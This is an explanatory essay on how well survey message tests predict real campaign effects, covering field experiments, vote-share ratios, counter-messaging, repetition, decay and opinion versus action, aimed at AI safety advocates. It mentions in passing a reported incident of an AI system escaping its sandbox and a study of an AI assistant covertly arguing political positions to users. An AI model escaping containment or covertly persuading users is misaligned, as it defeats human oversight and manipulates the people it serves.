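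### What field experiments on campaigns find

In a typical field experiment on campaigning, a campaign contacts a randomly chosen part of a voter list but not the rest. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments with nine new ones of home visits by canvassers. Their best estimate of the effect on which candidate people choose in a general election is zero. Most of the evidence concerns mail, phone calls and canvassing. Their best guess for television and online advertising is also zero, but it rests on fewer studies.

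The two parties' efforts cancelling out would not produce this result, because an opponent who doesn't know which voters the campaign contacted can't reply only to them. Contacted and uncontacted voters both hear the opponent's messages, and the experiment measures what the extra contact adds.

When campaigns contacted voters many months before an election, researchers who measured the effect straight away often found one, but it had faded by election day. Close to the election, the same tactics usually had no effect even at first, which fading can't explain. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by then voters have heard the arguments from both sides, remembered the ones they care about, and settled on their usual party.

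In Hewitt and colleagues' archive of survey tests, ads did less to improve people's feelings towards a candidate as election day approached, but their effect on vote choice showed no such decline. All the respondents were watching the ads for a survey, so reduced attention probably doesn't explain the weaker effect on feelings.

Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels to decide. These results are more encouraging for an AI organisation, because a campaign for safety tests has more in common with a ballot measure than with a presidential race, at least until the parties take opposite sides.

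Persuasion also worked in a few general elections. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes a pro-choice group that surveyed voters before Oregon's 2008 Senate election to find those who were pro-choice. The group mailed them the news that the incumbent was pro-life, and this changed how some of them voted. The mailer gave them new information about an issue on which they already had a view. By the same logic, an organisation might do better to tell supporters of AI safety tests that their senator opposes the tests than to explain again why AI is dangerous. It would first have to find those supporters, and finding such voters took a good deal of money and work in Kalla and Broockman's examples.

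### From survey points to votes

To work out how much testing is worth to a campaign, Hewitt and colleagues had to estimate how many votes an ad would win outside the survey. In the appendix to their article, they compare survey effects with estimates of television advertising's effects. They estimate that watching an ad in a survey changes people's stated voting intentions very roughly 100 times as much as one ordinary television exposure changes their votes.

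Nobody measured that ratio by following the same ads from the survey to the television. Hewitt and colleagues worked it out from the price of a vote. They started with an estimate by the political scientists Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw that television advertising in a Senate race wins one net vote for every $200. They then assumed that showing an ad to one person costs about 3 cents. Only about half of viewers vote, so reaching one voter costs 6 cents, and $200 pays for about 3,300 exposures of voters. One net vote per 3,300 exposures is 0.03 percent. But a person who switches sides changes the gap between the candidates by two votes, so the effect on one candidate's vote share is half as large:

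$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{0.06}{200} = 0.00015 = 0.015 \text{ percentage points}$$

For the survey side of the comparison, Hewitt and colleagues recoded the 2020 downballot respondents' answers as votes. On the 0-to-10 scale, an answer above the midpoint counted as a vote for the candidate, an answer at the midpoint as half a vote, and an answer below it as no vote. The average ad raised the candidate's vote share by 1.51 points, as corrected in the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. Dividing 1.51 by 0.015 gives about 100.

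Hewitt and colleagues repeated the exercise for the 2020 presidential race, this time also using estimates by the economists Spenkuch and Toniatti.

| Race | Estimate of what television achieves | Effect of one exposure on vote share (points) | Average survey effect (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downballot | $200 per vote (Sides and co-authors) | 0.015 | 1.51 | 100 |
| Presidential | $365 per vote (Sides and co-authors) | 0.008 | 1.07 | 130 |
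| Presidential | $170 per vote (Spenkuch and Toniatti) | 0.018 | 1.07 | 60 |
| Presidential | Effect per exposure (Spenkuch and Toniatti) | 0.017 | 1.07 | 60 |

The last row does not depend on an assumed ad price. Spenkuch and Toniatti found that ten exposures per person changed the gap between the candidates by 0.304 points. Dividing by ten and then by two gives 0.015 points per exposure. The appendix has 0.017, but the ratio is between 60 and 70 with either figure.

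The other rows depend heavily on prices. If reaching a voter cost 12 cents, $200 would pay for half as many exposures, each exposure would need twice the effect, and the downballot ratio would be 50. The ratio also combines every difference between the survey and the election. Viewers leave the room, see the other side's ads, forget, and sometimes vote differently from how they said they would. An organisation can't use the ratio to work out how much of the lost effect comes from inattention.

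If a ratio of 100 applied to the organisation's two texts, their effects of 6 and 3 points would shrink to 0.06 and 0.03 points. A million exposures to the present-harm text would then win over about 600 people, and a million to the long-future text about 300. These estimates are rough because the ratio comes from television ads for candidates. Kalla and Broockman's results for ballot measures suggest that more of the effect might remain on an issue without party labels.

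A ratio of this size also helps explain how television can win votes at $200 each even though Kalla and Broockman estimated an effect of zero. A field experiment would need about 11 million people per group to detect an effect of 0.06 points on an evenly split question, so experiments on a few thousand voters can find no effect even when there is one.

The choice between messages depends less on the ratio than on another assumption in the simulation. Hewitt and colleagues assumed that every ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion between the survey and the campaign, so an ad with twice the average survey effect wins ten votes per $1,000 of advertising when the average ad wins five. If they are right, the best ad in the survey is also the best on television, whether the ratio is 60 or 130. The assumption fails if viewers are more likely to ignore some ads than others, as in the example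 of the two leaflets, or if opponents can answer some messages more easily than others.

### Opposing messages

AI companies and others who oppose mandatory safety tests will reply to the organisation's campaign. They might argue that tests would slow innovation or give China the lead in AI. In the AI Impacts poll, people's estimates of the danger seemed to fall when counterarguments appeared below the argument. Political scientists have studied competing messages like these more carefully.

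Sniderman and Theriault (2004) asked people about government help for the poor and about whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. Seeing only one side's framing changed respondents' answers, but those who saw both sides' framing tended to choose the position that fitted their existing values. Chong and Druckman (2007) asked about an extremist group's rally and about limits on urban growth, and varied which frames people saw and how strong those frames were. They concluded that competition changes the influence of framing without removing it, and a strong frame could still win against a weak one.

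These findings suggest that testing messages without an opposing reply overstates the effect of most of them, some more than others. Suppose the present-harm text gives examples of AI harms that companies can say they have already fixed. Its effect might fall from 6 points to 2 once people have read the reply. The effect of the long-future text might fall only from 3 to 2.5 if the reply barely addresses extinction. The long-future text would then have the larger effect, even though the test without a reply ranked it lower.

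The staff could check for this by showing a random half of each group a reply written as an AI company would write it, ideally by someone who agrees with the company. The results would still differ from real debate, because the people shown the reply read both sides in full and in equal amounts. Outside the survey, a company with a large advertising budget may reach many people who never see the organisation's leaflet.

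Party loyalty can matter more than the arguments. *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* describes a survey experiment in which a nationally representative sample of Americans read that scientists agree on human-caused climate change. Partisan identity limited the message's effect, and the politicisation of science limited it even more. AI scientists' statements about extinction could lose some of their effect in the same way if one party came to treat them as the other side's propaganda.

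In *Conversation among critics*, an exchange about Alexander Coppock's research on persuasion, the political scientist John Sides asks for a real case in which information mattered as much as competing group cues. At some point, he says, people have to ask whether survey experiments "are getting us anywhere". Druckman answers that this standard is too high, since one could simply ask whether information matters at all. Druckman's question seems more useful for an organisation deciding whether to print a leaflet, because a message can be worth its cost without outweighing party loyalty.

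Even without a direct reply, a message competes with everything else people receive. Sister District, which campaigns for Democrats in state elections, found that its postcards raised turnout by 0.67 points in a 2021 experiment. The group's *Holding Anti-Abortion Legislators to Account* reports a smaller effect in a similar experiment in 2022. Sister District suggests the effect was smaller because voters were hearing from more campaigns that year. That is plausible, but the 2022 effect wasn't statistically significant, and two experiments could easily differ this much by chance.

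### Repetition

The differences described so far mostly lead surveys to overestimate a message's effect. Repetition could lead them to underestimate it, because a survey shows a text once and a campaign may show it dozens of times. Shenker-Osorio argues that many messages don't work until people have heard them often. Her best-known example is the 2004 attack on John Kerry's military record, which she says tested badly at first but wore away his credibility through repetition.

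This may be what happened, but the example can't establish it. Kerry could have lost for many reasons, and no one knows how he would have done if the attack had aired less often. Her account of same-sex marriage has the same weakness. In 2008, opponents of California's Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage, left gay and lesbian couples out of their advertising because research suggested that showing them would not persuade people, and the opponents lost. Later campaigns put families at the centre and did better, but public opinion had also changed by then. The Proposition 8 example shows only the undisputed point that a campaign can follow its research and lose.

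Repetition has mattered less in experiments. Chong and Druckman found that the quality of a frame mattered more than how often people saw it, and that repetition didn't make a weak argument strong. But their experiments were far smaller in scale than a year of television coverage, so they can't rule out the kind of effect Shenker-Osorio has in mind.

A similar complaint applies to field experiments, which often test just a few mailers or one visit. A pollster compared this with a medical trial in which "One group ate a single potato chip, the other had none." Neither group's health would change, but that wouldn't show that potato chips are harmless.

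Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2022) tested much heavier exposure in *The impact of digital advertising on turnout during the 2020 US presidential election*. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. The experiment covered 2 million voters in five battleground states whom Acronym considered persuadable. Acronym withheld its ads from a randomly chosen part of this group, and the rest saw them an average of 754 times each.

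The campaign changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points on average, with a 95 percent interval from −0.30 to 0.17. It may have had small, opposite effects on different groups, since turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The 0.7-point difference between the two groups was barely statistically significant.

These results are strong evidence that hundreds of exposures did not change overall turnout much. They are much weaker evidence about persuasion, because Aggarwal and colleagues had no data on whom people voted for. The ads were mainly meant to change which candidate people chose, and they could have done so without raising turnout. The experiment also took place in states already full of presidential advertising. In a debate that gets less coverage, 754 ads would make up a larger share of what people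 hear.

Multiplying the effect of one exposure by the number of exposures is not a reliable way to estimate a campaign's total effect. At 0.008 points each, 754 exposures would add up to 6 points of vote share, an extraordinary result in a presidential race. Later exposures almost certainly have less effect than early ones, and a social media ad that someone scrolls past probably has less effect than a television ad.

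Repetition may not strengthen every message equally, so it could affect which text the organisation should choose. Readers who find the long-future text strange could get used to the idea, while a shocking example in the present-harm text could lose its force by the fifth reading. Nobody has tested these particular guesses. The staff could do so by inviting the same respondents back several times over a few weeks, showing them the text each time and measuring their opinions at the end. This would cost several times as much as a single survey, so it makes most sense for an organisation that plans to run one message for months.

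### What people have already heard

Respondents may also have heard an argument before the survey, in which case hearing it again may have no effect. Druckman and Leeper (2012) call this a pretreatment effect, and it can lead researchers to conclude wrongly that the argument never persuaded anyone. Slothuus (2016) raises the same problem for research on political parties. Most respondents already know where the main parties stand, so telling them again in an experiment may have little effect, even if the parties shaped their opinions years ago.

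Suppose the present-harm text raises support by 6 points among people who are new to its argument and has no effect on anyone else. Two-thirds of respondents have already heard the argument in the news, which raised their support by 6 points at the time. Support is then 54 percent in the control group, up from 50 percent before the news coverage, and 56 percent in the group that reads the text, so the measured effect is 2 points. With 1,000 people per group, an effect of that size would be statistically significant only about one time in seven.

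Prior exposure to an argument matters a good deal in 2026, because AI is constantly in the news. A survey run in the week after the Hugging Face incident would have recruited many people who had just read about an AI system escaping its sandbox. A text about loss of control could easily have had no measurable effect on them, though it might have done well in 2023. An organisation that compared the two results could wrongly conclude that its argument had failed, when many people had already heard it.

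The control group's answers can help explain why a text has no effect. If the control group's support for safety tests is already high, the argument may have already persuaded people. If support is low, the argument probably doesn't persuade people, or they have heard it and rejected it. The staff can learn more by asking respondents, before they read anything, whether they have heard the argument. An effect only among newcomers would point to earlier exposure but wouldn't prove it, because people who follow AI news differ from other people in many ways. At the Harvard event, newcomers changed their estimates most.

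A null result of this kind is still useful to a campaigner. The people who receive the leaflet will have seen the same news as the survey respondents, so the leaflet probably won't persuade them either. The organisation would be right not to print it, but shouldn't tell others that the argument doesn't work. It could look for an audience that hasn't heard the argument, or for something new to tell those who have, as the pro-choice group in Oregon did.

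What people have already heard can also distort a survey's ranking of messages. News coverage in 2026 has included many stories about present harms and escaped AI systems, and fewer about unborn generations. The message about the long-term future could rank first in a survey because it is new to more people. That advantage would carry over to a leaflet printed the following week, but it would shrink if the media started covering the subject.

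### Do surveys rank messages correctly?

A survey test can help a campaign choose between messages if it ranks them correctly, and it can do that even if every effect is a hundred times smaller in the real campaign. Coppock and Green (2014) offer some support for this in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*. They compared the effects found in social science experiments that researchers had run in parallel in both settings. The rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean that the lab and the field put the effects in exactly the same order.

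The comparison covered 21 pairs of effects. Coppock and Green also calculated a correlation of 0.80 after correcting for noise in the estimates. *Errata On Coppock and Green (2015)* reports that this correction was too large and that the result should be 0.73, compared with 0.65 before correcting for noise. The rank correlation, also 0.73, is unaffected.

A correlation of 0.73 would still lead to many wrong choices between messages. If effects in both settings follow a bell curve, a survey that measured effects perfectly would put two randomly chosen messages in the right order about three times in four, compared with half the time by chance. Tappin and Hewitt assumed a correlation of 0.5 in their analysis of health campaigns, which would make the survey right two times in three. Real surveys have sampling noise, so they would do somewhat worse.

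The 21 pairs are also a poor match for message testing. They include research on gender and competition among children and on reputation in market transactions. The effects of such different treatments probably vary a lot, which makes the treatments easier to rank than two texts about the same danger. Coppock and Green also warn that researchers choose which experiments to run in both settings, and may be more likely to publish when the two sets of results agree.

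The Association for Psychological Science's *Do Great Results in the Lab Hold Up in the Field* describes a larger comparison by the psychologist Greg Mitchell, who took 217 pairs of lab and field results from 82 meta-analyses. Agreement between lab and field results was high overall but varied widely between branches of psychology. It was by far the best in industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, and lower in social psychology, which is closer to persuasion by leaflet.

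The best evidence would come from testing a dozen messages on one subject in a survey, running all of them in a real campaign, and comparing the two rankings. Field experiments are almost always too small for this. Hewitt and colleagues note that Kalla and Broockman's collection contained only one published experiment on candidates' television ads, and it was too small to compare one ad with another. If the organisation's texts had effects of 0.06 and 0.03 points in the field, telling them apart would take about 44 million people per text. Carnes and Henderson's postcard study comes closest, but it compared the same messages with and without forced attention and did not test whether the postcard that does best in a survey also does best when mailed.

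Neither side can therefore point to a direct test. Shenker-Osorio is right that a survey can't show which message will get noticed, stay persuasive after a rebuttal or work better with repetition. But her alternative relies on examples from campaigns that won or lost for many reasons, and it gives an organisation no way to find out when it has chosen badly. She does use surveys and randomised tests to improve how she makes an argument, though not to decide what position to take. She wants researchers to ask whether people believe a claim and would want to repeat it, as well as whether it changes their vote. An organisation could add both questions to its survey at little cost.

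It could also measure attention, which takes far fewer people than measuring opinions in the field. Suppose it posts each leaflet to a different random group of households, with a different web address on each version. If 0.5 percent of households visit one address and 1 percent visit the other, about 4,700 leaflets of each version would be enough to detect the difference. Visits don't measure persuasion, and some people will read a leaflet without going online. But if the text that did better in the survey also draws more visits, the staff have good reason to print it. If it draws half as many visits as the other, its 3-point lead in the survey may matter little in practice.

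## How long do the effects last?

Respondents in the invented test answered within minutes of reading. If legislators vote on safety tests in three months, the organisation needs to know how much of the 6-point effect will remain by then. Some treatment effects disappear within a week, while others are still detectable most of a year later.

### Asking the same people again

To measure this decay, researchers usually run a panel survey. They invite both the message group and the control group back days or weeks later and ask the same question, without showing the message again. Then they divide the later effect by the first one:

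$$\text{persistence ratio} = \frac{\text{effect at follow-up}}{\text{effect straight after the message}}$$

Researchers have to survey the control group again too, because news in the meantime can change everyone's opinions. If support rose in both groups over the month but rose faster in the control group, the message's effect would have shrunk even though support in the message group went up.

Suppose a text raises support by 3 points at once and by 1 point a month later, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point. The ratio is a third, so it looks as if two-thirds of the effect has gone. To find out which other ratios fit the data, researchers can multiply the first effect by a candidate ratio $r$, subtract the result from the later effect, and check whether the difference is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, $r$ fits when

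$$|1 - 3r| \le 1.96\sqrt{1 + r^2}$$

The ratio of the later effect to the initial one has a range of −0.36 to 1.52, so the effect may have vanished completely (a ratio of 0) or not faded at all (a ratio of 1). Even this wide range requires a standard error of 1 point, which takes about 5,000 people per group on an evenly split yes-or-no question. With 80,000 per group, the range would narrow to between 0.17 and 0.52.

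The errors in the two measurements are related because the same people answer both times. If the message group happens to contain more people who were already worried about AI, it will probably still contain more of them a month later, and this accidental gap will look like a lasting effect. Researchers can remove much of this gap by using a pretest.

Some published ratios are less certain than they look. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that a conversation with an AI made people more humble about their own knowledge, with a ratio of 1.02 after two weeks. But the 95 percent interval for the change over those weeks is about plus or minus half the original effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the gap between a persuasive chatbot and a neutral one grew from 0.107 to 0.128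 on an index of persuasion. The study had only about 50 participants, so this is weak evidence that the effect grew or even held steady.

Dropout makes the ratio harder to interpret. Suppose half the participants read a text carefully and half skim it, and it raises support by 6 points among the careful readers but has no effect on the rest. The average effect is initially 3 points. A month later, the effect on careful readers has halved to 3 points, but only they return, so the follow-up also shows 3 points and the ratio is 1. Researchers can avoid this mistake by calculating both effects for the people who answered both times, though the result then describes only those people.

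The text may also cause some people to drop out and make the groups less comparable, as the comprehension questions may have done in the study by Hou and colleagues. For example, readers who found a warning about extinction absurd might ignore the next invitation. Equal return rates across the groups make this less likely but don't rule it out.

### From days to months

In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) measured how quickly the effects of ads faded in a real campaign. In January 2006, they randomly chose when television ads for Texas governor Rick Perry would start and how many would run in 18 media markets. Pollsters interviewed new samples of voters every day, so the researchers could compare markets that had different amounts of advertising that week and the week before.

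According to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary of the experiment by the research network J-PAL, the ads improved Perry's standing by 4.73 points in the weeks they aired, but the effect was −0.17 points the following week. At full volume the ads cost about $3 million a week, or less than $5 for each voter won over, but little of that gain would have remained a week or two later.

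The Texas researchers grouped their data by week, so they couldn't say how many days the effect lasted. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) estimated this by linking local advertising to surveys. In the 2000 presidential race, half of an ad's effect disappeared in about four days, though a small part lasted at least six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, half disappeared in one or two days and no detectable effect lasted. Campaigns chose where to advertise, so these estimates depend more on statistical assumptions than the Texas ones do, but they also show rapid decay.

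Newspaper opinion pieces had much more durable effects. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, randomly assigned people recruited on Mechanical Turk to read nothing or one of five libertarian articles, on subjects such as a flat tax and the veterans' health system. *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* gives the corrected number of participants as 3,571. The articles initially changed opinions by between 0.43 and 0.92 points on a 7-point scale. About half of each effect remained after ten days, and the effects declined little further by day 30. By then 31 percent of participants had dropped out, at similar rates across the groups.

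The effects of conversations with AI systems fall in between. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked British adults about political issues again a month after they talked to GPT-4o. In two sets of conversations, 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained among people who answered both times.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, questioned 2,782 people again 5 to 10 months after a conversation with an AI or a human persuader. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

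| Study | Message | Time since the message | Share of the first effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerber and colleagues | Television ads for a governor | The following week | None detectable |
| Hill and colleagues | Presidential television ads | About 4 days | Half |
| Coppock and colleagues | Newspaper opinion pieces | 10 and 30 days | About half both times |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Conversation with an AI | One month | 36 to 42 percent |
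| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Conversation with an AI | 5 to 10 months | 14 percent |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Conversation with a human | 5 to 10 months | 5 percent, not distinguishable from zero |

None of the tests of AI risk messages by GovAI, AI Impacts, Wilson, Hoes and Gilardi, or Kestin and Soares measured opinions again on a later day. For now, an AI organisation has to rely mostly on evidence about other topics.

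### Why some effects last longer

Coppock and colleagues suggest that an article's initial effect comes partly from teaching readers something new and partly from bringing certain considerations to mind, which psychologists call priming. Priming wears off within days while the information stays, which would explain why the effect halved quickly and then levelled off.

This account also fits the Texas result. Perry's television ad showed landscapes and ordinary citizens and ended with "I'm proud of Texas. How 'bout you?", which gave voters little to learn. But his radio ads described more of his specific accomplishments, and they had no significant effect even while they aired. The 2026 AI conversations averaged about 37 factual claims each, yet most of their effect was gone within 5 to 10 months, so new information may slow decay but doesn't prevent it.

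How long a message's effect lasts may depend more on how much people think about the message than on what it contains. According to Hill and colleagues, some people judge a message as they receive it and store their updated opinion, which can survive after they have forgotten the message. Most people, they argue, form an opinion when someone asks, from whatever they can remember, so the effect fades as they forget. They cite an experiment by Chong and Druckman in which strong arguments about urban growth had mostly lost their effect after 21 days, except among a small group who scored highest on a test of how much they like to think things through.

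Hill and colleagues also describe older laboratory studies that often made effects last longer by repeating the message, having people write out their reactions, or reminding them later that it came from a credible source. An organisation could easily try the last two, for example by asking readers to write a sentence about what worried them most. The wider evidence on whether engagement makes effects last is mixed. In the 2026 study, the AI's persuasive effect kept at least as large a share of its initial size as that of human persuaders, even though the AI wrote long messages very quickly, which gave people less opportunity to argue back.

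How long a message's effect lasts also depends on what people hear afterwards. In experiments published in 2010, Chong and Druckman found that when opposing messages arrive days or weeks apart, most people give more weight to the latest one. Those who had thought carefully about the earlier message were more likely to stick with it. Their *Counter-Framing Effects* similarly reports that people who form strong opinions in response to a first message tend to defend them against a later reply. An AI company that answers the organisation's leaflet two weeks later may therefore win back many casual readers but fewer of those who took the leaflet seriously.

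An ordinary follow-up survey can't separate forgetting from the effect of opposing messages, because respondents keep reading the news between surveys. The staff could estimate the effect of an opposing message by sending one to a random half of each group after two weeks. If support falls only among people who received it, forgetting is probably not the main problem.

How long an effect lasts may also depend on the outcome measured. The effects that faded within days were on preferences between candidates, and the more durable ones were mostly on opinions about policies. Voters hear about candidates constantly during a campaign, whereas few people who read about a flat tax would have read much more about it that month. But urban growth is a policy issue, and opinions about it still mostly returned to where they had been.

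These explanations are hard to tell apart because the studies differ in so many ways. People saw Perry's ads at home, while respondents in the newspaper study were paid to read an article, which took them two to four minutes. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning people to read either a vivid text with few facts or a plainer one with many, then surveying both groups again after a month.

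A text about safety tests is more like a newspaper article than a candidate's advertisement. If people read it properly, the organisation might reasonably plan for a third to a half of the effect, or 2 to 3 of the 6 points, to remain after a month. That would be too optimistic for a leaflet that most people only glance at.

### Does the best message stay the best?

Decay, like inattention, can change which text is better only if one text loses a larger share of its effect than the other. Suppose the present-harm text relies on a shocking example that people soon forget. If it keeps only 20 percent of its 6-point effect after a month, while the long-future text keeps half of its 3-point effect, the remaining effects would be 1.2 points for the present-harm text and 1.5 for the long-future text.

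Some evidence suggests that rankings hold over time. In the 2026 study, the AI was 5.6 points more persuasive than the human persuaders at first and still 1.5 points ahead months later (95 percent interval 0.5 to 2.4). The five newspaper articles each lost roughly half their effect, so none faded much faster than the rest. However, they covered five different issues, and two texts about the same danger would probably have more similar effects to begin with.

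Hewitt and colleagues found that ads tended to keep their ranking when retested six months later. This suggests that a good ad still works when people see it later, but not that people remember it for longer.

Testing the ranking after a month takes a large sample. If both of the organisation's texts lose half their effect, the gap between them shrinks from 3 points to 1.5, and detecting it with 80 percent power takes about 17,400 people per text. With the same dropout as in the newspaper study, the organisation would have to recruit about 25,000 per text. A small organisation is better off choosing the text that does best immediately after reading, unless it has a specific reason to think that text's effect will fade faster.

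A cheaper follow-up is still useful for learning whether any effect lasts, particularly if several organisations share the cost. It needs only the main question, and it should go to everyone in the original test, including people who seemed unmoved.

### Timing and repeating a campaign

If effects fade within days, a campaign should spend most of its money shortly before the decision it wants to influence. Suppose each day of advertising raises support for safety tests by 0.1 points, and half of that increase fades every four days. Thirty days of ads ending on the day of a vote would leave support about 0.6 points higher. Starting a month earlier would add almost nothing, because the effects of the earlier ads would have almost completely faded by the vote.

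If the organisation instead ran all thirty days' ads in the last five days, support would be about 2.2 points higher on the day of the vote. This assumes that six times as many ads in a day have six times the effect, which is generous, and that each day's effect fades completely. If half of each day's effect were permanent, as the newspaper study might suggest, the steady campaign would leave support about 1.8 points higher and the concentrated one 2.6. Timing would then matter much less, and early work would be worth more.

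An AI organisation often won't know when the decision will come. A bill may stall for a year and then, after an accident, move in a week. Hill and colleagues argue that a continuous flow of messages can sustain short-lived effects, so a modest campaign that keeps running may be safer than one large burst, though the organisation has to keep paying for it. Kalla and Broockman, whose field experiments found that early persuasion fades by election day, write in Good Authority that campaigns don't yet know how to make it last.

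Repeating a message can also be harder than it sounds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI assistant covertly argued for or against a universal basic income over eight weeks. Only 44 percent of the participants assigned to this treatment had any conversations in which it did so, and the average was 1.2 such conversations. The experiment therefore shows little about what dozens of repetitions would do.

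Even a brief effect is valuable if people act before it fades. Hill and colleagues found in county voting records from 2000 that the short-lived effects of advertising carried over into votes on election day. An organisation that wants people to call their senators should therefore put the phone number in the message and ask them to call that day.

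## Do people who change their answers also act differently?

In the invented message test, support for safety tests rose by 6 points, but that rise puts little pressure on a legislator unless people also sign a petition, call an office or change their vote.

### Five outcomes that tests run together

Campaigners often describe a change in any of the following outcomes as persuasion. The last column gives a reason someone could change on that outcome and go no further.

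| Outcome | Example of a question or measure | Why a person might stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the risk is real | Could AI escape human control? | They think no law would help |
| Support for a policy | Should the government require safety tests? | They rarely think about it again |
| Priority given to the issue | Is AI one of the three issues that matter most to your vote? | They don't know what to do about it |
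| Intention to act | Would you sign a petition for safety tests? | They forget, or the form is too much trouble |
| Action | A link to a real petition | |

The wording of a question can make these outcomes hard to tell apart. At the Harvard event, Kestin and Soares asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People can agree with that without ranking AI above any other issue, so their answers may reflect belief more than priority. The respondents who ranked messages for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* were at best predicting their own intentions.

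Wide support for a policy may change little if few supporters give the issue priority. Suppose 70 percent of voters support safety tests and 30 percent oppose them. Suppose also that only one supporter in 50 would change their vote over the issue, compared with one opponent in ten, perhaps because many opponents work for AI companies. A senator who backs the tests could then win over 1.4 percent of voters but lose 3 percent.

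A message that raises support to 76 percent by winning over lukewarm opponents barely helps the senator, whose gain rises only to about 1.5 percent. A message that changed nobody's opinion of the tests but got one supporter in 20 to base their vote on them would raise the gain to 3.5 percent, and backing the tests would then win votes. A survey that measured only support would rank the first message higher, even though the second would help the senator more.

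### What AI messages change

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, measured several outcomes for the same messages. Some of their 2,142 American respondents read about the energy that AI uses, others read about how AI can save energy, and a control group read nothing. The text about AI's energy use lowered belief that AI would be good for the environment by 29 points on a scale from −100 to 100. It raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points on a scale of the same length.

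The negative text also reduced how much people intended to use AI in future, but it had no detectable effect on whether they would choose an AI-enabled thermostat. The positive text made people keener on the thermostat without changing their general plans to use AI. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this is partly because the positive text was about saving energy in buildings, which is what such a thermostat does, while the negative text was about AI in general. People's stated plans may therefore change most when a message is about the specific thing they are asked to do. The experiment did not measure actual purchases or use of AI.

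A larger study, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), came closer to measuring action. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, although the main parties' most recent election programmes contained little on the subject.

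The other respondents read a statement by a fictitious politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned of worse working conditions and fewer jobs. In the optimistic version, he or she promised growth, and the balanced version combined the two. Everyone could then choose one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements, or none.

The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points but had no detectable effect on willingness to sign a petition. The balanced statement raised support for intervention by 4 points but lowered willingness to sign by 3.5 points. An organisation that had measured only policy opinions would have counted both statements as successes. Even the changes in opinion may have been brief, since Battiston and colleagues found no remaining differences in policy opinions between the groups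 when they questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later.

Almost 43 percent of respondents said they would sign a petition, and about 3 percent did. The design may explain part of this gap, because the survey company allowed the link to the petition only on the final screen, some time after people had said they would sign. The researchers also couldn't match signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read, so their experiment shows how the statements affected intentions but not signing.

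The statements were about jobs and the economy, so a warning about extinction might work differently. Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines that made AI seem more capable of causing existential harm. Before their third experiment, they also recorded whether people supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they signed one. Their article lists both outcomes but gives no results for either. They have made their data public, so another researcher could check whether the headlines led anyone to sign.

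As with inattention and decay, the gap between what people say and what they do can change which text is better only if the gap is wider for one text than for the other, for instance because one mainly produces half-hearted promises. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to measure the effects of many messages on both opinions and actions. Most such research is about climate change.

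### Climate messages and costly actions

The effect of a message often shrinks as the outcome gets further from what the message says. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* told people that scientists agree humans are changing the climate. The message corrected their estimates of how many scientists agree by 0.47 standard deviations. It strengthened their own beliefs about climate change by 0.06 to 0.10 and had no direct effect on support for public action.

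Averaging several outcomes into one index can hide this pattern. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* reports that newspaper articles raised climate sceptics' scores by 0.072 standard deviations on an index of belief, policy support, action and donations. Belief in the urgency of climate change rose by 0.230, so if the index is a simple average of the four, the other three rose by an average of only about 0.02.

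Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested whether well-known messages lead people to give money. A megastudy is one large experiment that compares many messages on the same outcomes. In a registered report, the journal agrees in principle, before seeing the results, to publish the study, so a disappointing finding is less likely to go unpublished.

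Voelkel and colleagues began with five replications of three highly cited strategies, involving 3,216 people, and found limited evidence that the strategies were persuasive. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, with little difference between supporters of different parties. None increased donations to environmental causes. The researchers conclude that messages alone are unlikely to do much to change behaviour that requires personal sacrifice. They could say little about why the best messages worked, because those messages changed several factors at once that might explain the effects.

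The donation result is stronger evidence against large effects than against small ones. If the ten message groups and a control group were equal in size, each had about 1,230 people. With a single measurement, comparing two groups of that size gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.11 standard deviations. On a 100-point attitude scale with a standard deviation of 25, gains of 1 to 4 points are 0.04 to 0.16 standard deviations. The study could easily have missed effects of the same relative size on donations.

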